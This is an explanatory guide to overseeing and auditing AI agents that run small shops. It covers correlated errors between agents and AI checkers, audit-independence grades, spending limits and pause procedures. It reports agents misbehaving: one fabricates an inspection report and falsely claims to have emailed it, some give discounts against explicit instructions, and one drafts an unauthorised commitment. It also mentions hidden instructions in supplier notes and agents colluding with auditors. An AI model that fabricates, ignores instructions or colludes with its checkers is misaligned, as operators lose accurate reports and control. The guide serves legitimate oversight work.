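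A longer history still doesn't show whether a claim is true. An Andon Labs employee asked one agent for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The agent gave him a link, an inspection date and a list of findings, and claimed to have emailed him a copy. A reviewer who saw only the conversation would find a normal request and a helpful answer. The agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it didn't have the file, so a reviewer who could read that reasoning would have had a better chance of catching the fabrication, though opening the link would have been a simpler test.

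A shop's AI reviewer therefore needs read-only access to the bank feed, the card processor's list and the clerk's counts, as well as the agent's messages.

### An AI manager on the same model

In Project Vend, Anthropic made a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive of the shop, with authority over the first agent, Claudius. Seymour Cash told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision. Seymour Cash cut back on discounts and free items but granted more refunds and store credits.

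Anthropic reports that Cash, the shop's chief executive, refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of nearly 90%. Some of the approved requests may have been fair, such as refunds for goods that never arrived, but Anthropic doesn't break them down. Still, it suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash.

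Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many weaknesses. For instance, neither objected to the illegal onion contract until an employee mentioned the law. Disobedience doesn't seem to have been the problem, since Andon Labs never saw an agent try to get around its chief executive's decisions in a deployment with a similar hierarchy.

This was not a controlled experiment, because Anthropic changed the shop's tools and instructions during the same phase. It also doesn't report trying a chief executive that ran on another company's model. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Those lookups brought in facts from outside the conversation, which a second agent with the same habits didn't necessarily do.

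### How often both miss the same error

When two checkers miss an error for the same reason, such as relying on the same AI model, engineers call it a common-cause miss. A short calculation shows how much these misses weaken a second check.

Suppose the agent and the checker each miss a share *p* of errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss a given error with probability *p*². The correlation *r* measures how far the true figure departs from that. It is the difference between the actual chance of a joint miss and *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*), which is the largest that difference can be:

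r = (chance that both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.10 and 1,000 errors, the agent misses 100. The table shows what the checker adds.

| Correlation *r* | Errors both miss, out of 1,000 | Of the agent's 100 misses, how many the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.44 | about 50 | about 50 |
| 0.77 | about 79 | about 21 |
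| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The 0.44 comes from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine AI models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models carried about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), so *r* is 0.44 if nine judges are worth two votes. The average *r* Kohli measured on the main set of questions was slightly lower, at 0.39, which would lower the joint miss rate in the example from about 5% to 4.5%.

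All nine models were wrong on 51 of those 1,000 questions. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such question on average. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. These were language questions, and people also disagreed on some of them, so the correlation for bookkeeping errors could be higher or lower.

The 0.77 figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared 568 forecasts by models from three companies. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting differs from checking invoices because one surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once.

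Using another company's model for the checker should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, were more likely to agree when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, but that isn't a reason to choose a worse checker. If better models cut *p* to 0.05 but raised *r* to 0.6, about 3% of errors would get past both, still less than 5%.

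Agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove that they're right. In a small comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 science questions wrong, though they may not have chosen the same wrong answers.

Whether adding more checkers helps depends on why their misses overlap, and a test of two checkers can't settle that. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations that both fit a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44. In the first, some errors get past every checker built on the shared technology. In the second, errors vary in difficulty, and an extra checker always has some chance of catching what the others missed.

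| Number of checkers | All miss, if some errors defeat every one | All miss, if errors vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

A hidden instruction that fools a whole family of models would fit the first explanation, and a smudged invoice would fit the second. In the first case, the operator would waste money on seven more checkers.

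### Grading an audit's independence

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed giving every audit of an agent three grades, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover who controls the auditor, what technology it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, reviewing their own work | The same model version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
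| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the agent can't alter but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited business pays | A different company's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Signed, tamper-evident logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | Someone a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No shared AI model; fixed rules for the important checks | Records from protected hardware that can prove which code ran |

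The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so a regulator's auditor who uses the agent's own model to read the agent's own account would get a 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that strength in two of the protections can't make up for weakness in the third, because anyone who wants an undeserved clean report has to defeat only one. If a provider won't disclose which model it uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1.

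By this standard, Project Vend's AI chief executive was barely an independent check, because it used the same model as the agent it supervised and was part of the same organisation. Andon Labs' report doesn't name the models behind its reviewers, so an outsider couldn't grade their technology above 1.

A single overall grade can mislead, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. In their calculations, an internal team with different technology and well-protected records outperforms an outside firm with middling grades on all three measures, despite having a lower overall grade. They want auditors to publish all three grades. A shop owner would also need the separate grades to decide what to fix, because switching to another company's model does not protect a log that the provider can rewrite.

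### The purchasing example and its assumed numbers

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an agent that does the three-way match on orders, deliveries and invoices. They consider four faults and calculate how many of the ones the agent missed would be both caught and reported under different audits.

| Fault | The agent reports on itself | Internal team with a second agent from the same model family | Outside firm with different technology and protected records |
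|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has a new payee | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Someone at the business alters the log of warnings | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

The 5.9% takes two steps. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the agent's misses have a cause that also affects a checker from the same model family. Of 100 faults the agent missed, the checker therefore misses those 90 and catches nearly all of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, perhaps because the news is unwelcome to its managers:

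9.9% caught × 0.6 reported = 5.9%

No one measured the 90% or the 60%. If the first ranges from 80% to 95% and the second from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the internal team might find by testing the records itself, so 5.9% is the second agent's contribution, not a forecast for the whole audit.

The high figures for the outside firm depend on assumptions too. Its technology grade assumes both a mix of models and a program that applies fixed rules. The 77.3% drops to 45.8% under the less generous assumption that the models are no more independent than Kohli's panel on faults the rules can't settle.

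The zeros in the internal team's column come from another assumption, that altered logs and secret coordination leave no usable trace in records the provider can rewrite. This is reasonable if all the evidence comes from the log, but in a real shop, an unexpected charge on the bank statement might still lead someone to the altered entry.

In the same model, an outside firm that uses the agent's AI model family catches at least 8.9% of each type of fault, while an internal team with different technology and protected records catches at least 51.6%. The comparison is more useful than the exact percentages. If the assumptions are even roughly right, an operator who pays for an outside audit should ask what software the auditor will use.

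### What fixed rules add

A deterministic check doesn't use an AI model, so it can't fail because of a flaw in one. If a hidden instruction causes both the agent and an AI reviewer to accept an invoice, a program that compares the invoice number with earlier ones will still reject a duplicate. The program and the agent can still make the same mistake for other reasons. If both read the same incomplete bank feed, both will miss the absent transactions. The person who wrote the program may also have misunderstood the shop's rules in the same way as whoever wrote the agent's instructions.

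Fixed rules can miss many errors. Panda tested a program that checked 15 relationships in the accounts of 43 large US companies, such as whether profit was the same in two statements. The program missed about 47% of the nearly 2,000 errors that Panda planted. It found every planted mismatch between statements, because its rules covered those, but only 14% of the errors in comparisons with the previous year. It raised no false alarms, partly because Panda chose rules that the correct accounts always satisfied.

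Adding more rules didn't solve this. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. One of the new rules compared a company's spending on equipment with its total cash flow from investing, which can also include buying another business or selling shares. Similarly, a rule that a shop's bank deposits must each match a sale would catch an unrecorded sale, but it would also flag a supplier's refund and money the owner put in.

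Fixed rules also can't judge whether the shop needed 60 lavender candles or whether a customer's complaint deserved a refund. A rule can flag a refund above $50 or an order for more than two months' stock, but someone then has to review it. An AI reviewer may help, because it can read the customer's messages and explain why the refund seems odd. Its opinion should be used to choose what a person examines, not to approve or block the payment.

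### Tests with planted errors

Nobody knows how many errors real books contain, so to measure how many a checker catches, researchers have to plant errors and keep a list of them. Several 2026 studies tested AI auditors this way.

Panda gave 14 AI models 105 sets of accounts, 62 of which contained a planted error. Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts as wrong. Seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set, so they caught all the planted errors without distinguishing correct accounts from wrong ones.

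The instructions were partly responsible, because they included a checklist of totals while the accounts listed only some of the items behind each total. For example, GPT-4.1 correctly added Cisco's listed current assets to get $18.2 billion, but reported an error because the stated total was $35.0 billion, which included assets that weren't listed. Claude Sonnet 4 got all 105 right, but some planted figures had stray decimals that made them easy to spot, and its detection rate fell to 79% after Panda rounded them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, flagged everything.

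An older study, *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raised no false alarms on correct statements when they also had the transactions. But GPT-4 completed every step of an audit, including correcting the statement, in only about 4% of cases with a single error. The two studies used different accounts and instructions, and false alarms evidently depend heavily on what the checker receives.

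Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested whether an AI auditor checks agents' reports or just repeats them. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain and reported any problem, often guessing where it began. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps and asked an auditor from a different company to identify that step. In runs where the agents used GPT-4.1 Mini and none had suspected the right step, the auditor identified it from their reports only 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With the original documents, the same auditor was right in 60.3% of those cases.

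When the agents had suspected the wrong step, deleting the line with their suspicions raised the auditor's success rate from 4.1% to 45.2%. The auditor received no new evidence, but it had been following the agents' guesses. When the agents had suspected the right step, deleting the line lowered its success rate from 70.5% to 55.7%. Newer auditors had the same weakness. In cases where the same agents had suspected the wrong step, deleting the line raised GPT-5's success rate from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

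False accusations spread in the same way. In nearly 8,000 clean runs where every agent stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% or 62.6% of runs, depending on which model the agents used. When an earlier version of the auditor's instructions stated that a defect existed, the auditor accepted this in most of the clean runs.

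The result comes from simulated supply chains, but a shop owner can apply it easily. The checker should read the invoice, the clerk's count and the bank statement entry, and record its conclusion, before it sees the agent's explanation. The owner should also ask the checker whether anything is wrong rather than what is wrong, because the second question suggests that something must be.

An AI checker can also miss more errors when it has more to check at once. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted typing errors, reversed statements and absurd sentences in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 50% in single papers and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches, where it invented findings instead. One model's performance on academic papers is weak evidence of how well another would check a ledger. Auditors can still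 give the checker a few transactions at a time and use a program to confirm that every entry it quotes exists, since both precautions are simple.

An AI that summarises the log before another AI checks it can introduce errors. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested this arrangement partly on simulated banking tasks. Of 15 false alarms on harmless sessions, 14 came from mistakes by the AI that wrote the summary, which was Claude Opus 5 in six cases, and one reflected a real discrepancy in the data.

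### What a shop's own test should report

None of these studies measured how often a shop's agent and its checker miss the same bookkeeping error. Ghanem and Al-Bander call for a study that plants faults in agents' work and compares checkers that share different amounts of technology with those agents. An operator could run a small version of this test on a copy of last month's records, planting duplicate bills, wrong payees, missing refunds and short deliveries in some batches and leaving others correct.

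The results should list the share of errors caught for each type, because a checker that finds every duplicate may miss every missing refund. They should also include false alarms, because an operator who gets too many may soon stop reading the warnings. For example, if 10 of a month's 300 entries are wrong, and the checker catches eight of them but also flags 10% of the correct entries, 29 of its 37 warnings are false.

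A checker is hard to judge without both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Gupta tested a system that combines fixed rules with small AI models and reported how quickly it detected violations, but not what share it missed. The false-alarm rate is given as under 7% in the text but 9% in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on Panda's 43 correct sets of accounts, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

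To estimate the overlap, the operator should have both the agent and the checker review the same planted errors separately. Suppose there are 100, each misses 20, and both miss 12. Unrelated misses would have produced about four joint misses, so the correlation is:

r = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

The checker catches 80% of errors overall but only eight of the 20 that the agent missed. The operator can repeat the test with another company's model, then with the original documents in place of the agent's summary, to see which change helps it catch more of those 20. A third checker is worth testing only on the 12 errors that both missed.

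## How soon errors must be found and what checking is worth

Even a checker that recognises every error can't report one until it runs. The time between an error and its discovery is the detection lag. A business that reconciles its books once a month accepts a lag of up to a month, which may be tolerable when a clerk makes a few purchases a week. An agent can repeat a mistake with every customer who asks, so its owner has good reason to check more often. But checks cost money, and the example shop, which makes $900 of gross profit a month, can't pay someone to go through its records every hour.

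How often to check depends on the kind of error. A small recurring error, such as repeatedly selling a mug for less than it cost, loses a little money every day until somebody fixes it, so finding it sooner saves money. A single large commitment, such as the Happy Hour promise of $50,000 of credit for $1,000, can ruin a shop before any check runs.

### The best interval for finding leaks

Suppose a check costs *c* dollars and the operator runs it every *T* days. Checking then costs *c*/*T* a day.

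If *a* new leaks start each day, *aT* of them start between one check and the next. A leak that starts just after a check lasts nearly *T* days, and one that starts just before the next check lasts almost no time, so the average is *T*/2. If each leak loses *L* dollars a day, the leaks lose *aT* × *T*/2 × *L* between checks. Dividing by *T* gives *aLT*/2 a day, so the total is:

daily cost = c/T + aLT/2

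A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total stops falling where its slope, −c/T² + aL/2, is zero, which gives:

best T = √(2c / (aL))

Suppose a check costs $10, which pays for about 27 minutes of a clerk's time at $22 an hour. If a new leak starts every ten days (*a* = 0.1) and loses $20 a day, the best interval between checks is √10, or about 3.2 days.

| Days between checks | Checking, per day | Leaks, per day | Total over 30 days |
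|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $330 |
| 3.2 | $3.13 | $3.20 | $190 |
| 7 | $1.43 | $7.00 | $253 |
| 30 | $0.33 | $30.00 | $910 |

With monthly checks, the leaks alone would cost the example shop $900 a month, its entire gross profit. Daily checks cost more than necessary but are much safer than monthly ones.

These inputs are invented, and a new operator won't know the real ones. But because the formula takes a square root, a wrong estimate has a limited effect on the total cost. An operator who overestimates the cost of leaks by a factor of four will check twice as often as necessary and spend only 25% more than the minimum. The cost of each check affects the interval just as much. If a program can compare the bank feed with the ledger for ten cents, the best interval drops to about eight hours.

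The formula assumes that leaks start at random and at a steady rate, that each loses the same amount every day, and that nobody notices one between checks. It also assumes that every check finds every leak and that the operator fixes them immediately. Some of these assumptions will often be wrong. For example, if customers share a faulty discount code, the daily loss could start at $20 and double each day, for a total of $140 after three days and $2,540 after seven.

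If each check catches only half the leaks present, the average leak lasts 1.5 intervals instead of 0.5, and the best interval between checks falls to 1.8 days. These figures hold only if each check has an independent chance of catching the leak. A checker with the same blind spot as the agent will miss the same leak however often it runs.

Late data also adds to the lag. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to payment cards for AI agents, explains that a purchase usually settles one or two days after the card company authorises it. Waiting two days for settled charges would add $4 a day to the cost of leaks in the example, whatever the interval. A program can check authorisations instead, but it should check the settled amounts later because they can differ from the authorised ones.

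Some delays also make money harder to recover. Stripe gives a business 110 days after a charge clears to submit a dispute. An operator who checked card charges every three months would sometimes have less than three weeks left to dispute one.

### Why frequent checks can't stop one ruinous promise

Suppose the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of making a commitment that costs $49,000. That adds an average of $49 a day to the shop's costs, nearly eight times the combined cost of leaks and checks at the best interval. *T* has no effect on this amount, so checking every hour wouldn't reduce it. The average also understates the danger, because a shop with $2,550 in cash could not survive one such loss.

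In February 2026, a cryptocurrency agent called Lobstar Wilde misread a request for a small donation and sent its entire holding of one token to a social media user, according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). This AI-generated database entry values the tokens at $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts the value at about $250,000 and reports that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended amount. On either valuation, the intended gift was worth less than $500, so a cap of $1,000 per transfer would have allowed the gift and blocked the mistake. A check one minute later could only have recorded the loss, because nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer.

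Gong also distinguishes advice from action, noting that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, while a payment instruction changes who owns and owes what.

Quick checks can still help when the shop has time to cancel. If a supplier accepts cancellations for two days, a daily check will find every bad order in time, while a weekly check will find about two in seven in time. The operator can't rely on being able to cancel a card payment to a stranger, or a promise to a customer who insists that the shop keep it.

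### Limits that apply before the agent acts

A limit has to be enforced by software that the agent can't change, or by a person. An instruction to the agent is much weaker. Stan reports that Luna had to be reminded of its own staff policy before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs says a common mistake among its vending agents is giving discounts despite explicit instructions not to.

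The example shop might use these limits:

| Limit | Amount | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Balance in the agent's account | $500, topped up weekly | The agent takes on a debt |
| Each order | $200; the operator approves larger ones | The agent places many small orders |
| Each day's spending | $250 | A supplier adds fees later |
| Minimum price | Cost of the item, card fee and delivery | The agent refunds the customer afterwards |
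| Store credit | $20 per customer and $100 in total | The agent promises credit in a chat |
| Contracts | The operator signs any loan, booking or deal that the shop can't cancel | The agent agrees to one by email |

The balance cap is the simplest limit. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe checks that the account has enough money, the card is active and the spending rules allow the purchase before approving it. An agent with $500 in its account therefore can't spend the $2,000 that the operator keeps elsewhere.

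But this depends on the kind of card. The Star reported that Luna had a debit card, whereas Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says it was a corporate credit card. A credit card or a loan could let an agent spend more than the balance, and bzh.life reports that Luna applied for credit while setting up the shop.

Limits on orders and daily spending also need care. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* gives a default limit of $500 a day for a new card if the operator sets none. Setting only a monthly limit may remove that daily protection, so setting both is safer. Stripe can take up to 30 seconds to add up recent spending, which is long enough for an agent to place several orders. Its daily limits restart at midnight UTC, or 5 p.m. in San Francisco in summer, so an agent could spend two days' allowance within minutes. Later fees and tips can also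 push the total above the limit. Keeping a small balance helps contain the loss in each case.

The operator's own program can also approve or decline each charge. By default, it has two seconds to answer before Stripe falls back on the card's rules. Nobody can read an invoice that quickly, so the program should check each charge against orders the operator has already approved. The card's own rules should be strict enough to protect the shop if the program stops working. For one-off purchases, a single-use card prevents a second charge. Stripe's tools can allow an agent to create cards, but the agent shouldn't have this permission because it might issue itself a new card with a fresh limit.

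These card controls don't limit what an agent can promise in a message, and the Happy Hour agent created its huge debt without using a card. The software that issues store credit should refuse amounts above the cap, and the shop should tell customers that credit is valid only with a code from that software. A customer could still argue that the agent's promise was binding, so a person should approve any offer above the limits before the agent makes it.

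Andon Labs used this kind of approval with one vending agent. A customer who pretended to have $1 million asked it to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some, adding that it was ready to move quickly, but a human reviewer stopped the email.

Contracts need separate approval because the first payment can be small even when the total commitment is large. Andon Market's lease costs $7,500 a month, but three years of rent comes to $270,000, almost three times Luna's budget. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders helped sign it. A card limit of $10,000 a month would have allowed every rent payment, even if the shop could not afford the whole lease.

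### What human fraud cases show about delay

Nobody has published a large dataset on how long shop agents' errors go undetected. The closest evidence is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases, described by investigators, in which people had defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median case lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. Frauds that ended within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years.

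Small organisations lost as much as large ones. The median loss was $126,000 at those with fewer than 100 employees, $110,000 at those with 100 to 999, $100,000 at those with 1,000 to 9,999, and $123,000 at larger ones. A loss of that size is much worse for a small firm. Among retailers of all sizes, the median was $59,000.

Duration and loss also varied with how the fraud came to light:

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration | Median loss |
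|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months | $66,000 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months | $138,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months | $163,000 |
| Management review | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Tip | 12 months | $138,000 |
| External audit | 18 months | $334,000 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 24 months | $500,000 |

The loss figures are approximate, since a chart elsewhere in ACFE's report gives different medians for some methods. They also don't always rise with duration. Frauds found by reconciliation were caught four months sooner than those found by tips, but had cost more. Perhaps reconciliation is better at finding schemes that take a lot of money quickly.

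Frauds at organisations that carried out surprise audits lasted half as long as frauds at those that didn't (8 months against 16) and cost about half as much ($74,000 against $149,000). This doesn't show that the audits caused the difference, because 52% of the larger organisations used them, compared with 16% of the small ones, and a firm that pays for surprise audits probably has other controls as well. The sample also contains only discovered frauds, and ACFE asked each investigator for the largest recent case, so ordinary frauds may well be smaller.

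Only 11% of these frauds involved no concealment. An agent that misreads a price usually leaves the evidence in plain view, so the operator should find the error much sooner than 12 months. But an agent doesn't show colleagues personal warning signs such as living beyond one's means, an example given in ACFE's *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026).

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. An agent-run shop should therefore give its clerk, customers and suppliers a phone number that reaches the operator directly. It also has good reason to prevent losses, since 56% of the defrauded organisations recovered nothing.

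In ACFE's figures, the typical loss from false refunds and similar schemes at the till was $1,200 a month, or about $40 a day. Using $40 instead of $20 in the interval formula would shorten the best interval from 3.2 days to 2.2. This only gives a sense of scale, because the figures can't show how often an agent starts a new leak.

### A schedule for the example shop

An operator can combine several cheap checks with a few expensive ones. If daily software checks catch four of every five new leaks, the leaks they miss start once every 50 days. The best interval for the operator's $10 check is then √(20 / 0.4), or about seven days. If only a full stock count could find leaks that start every 100 days and lose $5 a day, an hour-long count costing $22 would be worth doing about once a month.

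| When | What to check | Who does it | Result that pauses spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each transaction | Payee, invoice number, order size, daily total and minimum price | A program with fixed rules; the operator for orders above $200 | An attempt to pay an unapproved payee, or three blocked orders in a day |
| Every day | Sales and card payments, bank charges and orders, new credit, and promises in messages | A program makes the comparisons; the operator reads the exceptions and flagged messages | A charge with no order, a sale still unpaid after two days, or a promise above a limit |
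| Every week | Ten stock items, overdue refunds, sales below cost, next week's rota and the cash left | The clerk counts; the operator reviews the rest | A stock gap above $50 that nobody can explain by the next day, or an overdue refund that the agent has marked as paid |
| Every month | Bank and supplier records, all stock, unpaid bills, and profit after wages and the AI bill | The operator or a bookkeeper; the clerk counts | An unexplained difference above $100, or a loss above the amount the operator set beforehand |
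| After a model change | Standard test requests, planted errors, permissions and limits | The operator, before the new model can spend | Any breach of a limit, or more missed errors than before |

The thresholds are starting points for a shop with $2,600 of monthly sales. A blocked payment doesn't always mean that the agent is faulty, since a real supplier may have changed its bank account. But a false alarm would cost this shop little, because it earns about $30 of gross profit a day and can keep selling the stock on its shelves while the agent's card is off. A busy café that needs fresh bread every morning would lose more, so it should have a person ready to place the next day's order.

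The rota check is weekly because some errors must be found before a certain date. SFist reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for Andon Market's opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. A monthly review would have found that mistake too late to fix it.

After a model change, the operator should lower the limits and check more often until the new model has its own track record. If leaks start four times as often as before, the best interval between checks in the original example halves to 1.6 days.

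### Pausing the agent without stopping the shop

A pause should prevent new commitments while the shop keeps the ones it has already made. That is much easier if the operator pays wages, rent, refunds and large suppliers from an account the agent can't use. The example shop could keep $1,150 of its $2,550 in cash there: $600 for running costs, $400 for a delivery on its way and $150 for refunds.

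When a check triggers a pause, the shop can follow these steps:

1. The program makes the agent's card inactive and blocks new orders, price changes, credits and offers. It does this automatically, because the alarm may come at night.
2. The operator saves the log, messages, price list and stock record before anyone corrects them.
3. The operator lists every open order, refund, bill and shift, using records from the bank, suppliers and customers as well as the agent's own list.
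4. The operator pays what is due from the other account, and decides which doubtful orders to cancel. Charges that the card company authorised before the pause may still settle, so the agent's account needs enough money to cover them.
5. Customers and suppliers get a message with the operator's phone number. The agent can still answer questions about opening hours.

Regular bills shouldn't be on the agent's card, because freezing the card could cut off the electricity or the website. Wages shouldn't depend on the agent either. According to SFist, Andon Labs guarantees the pay of Andon Market's staff, and people arrange that pay when Luna, the agent, cancels a shift, so freezing Luna's card wouldn't stop anyone's wages.

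Someone also has to be available to do the agent's work while it is paused. The Andon Labs staff who handled refunds for the vending machines once failed to respond for more than 30 minutes while customers were asking for their money. The AI chief executive filled its reasoning with talk of an "apocalypse" and created many pointless notes and tasks. During a pause, the operator should tell the agent which person is handling refunds and prevent it from promising dates or compensation.

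Before turning the card back on, the operator should find the cause, correct the records and repeat the check that failed. The agent can then resume work at half its usual limits for two weeks, while the operator reads the exceptions every day.
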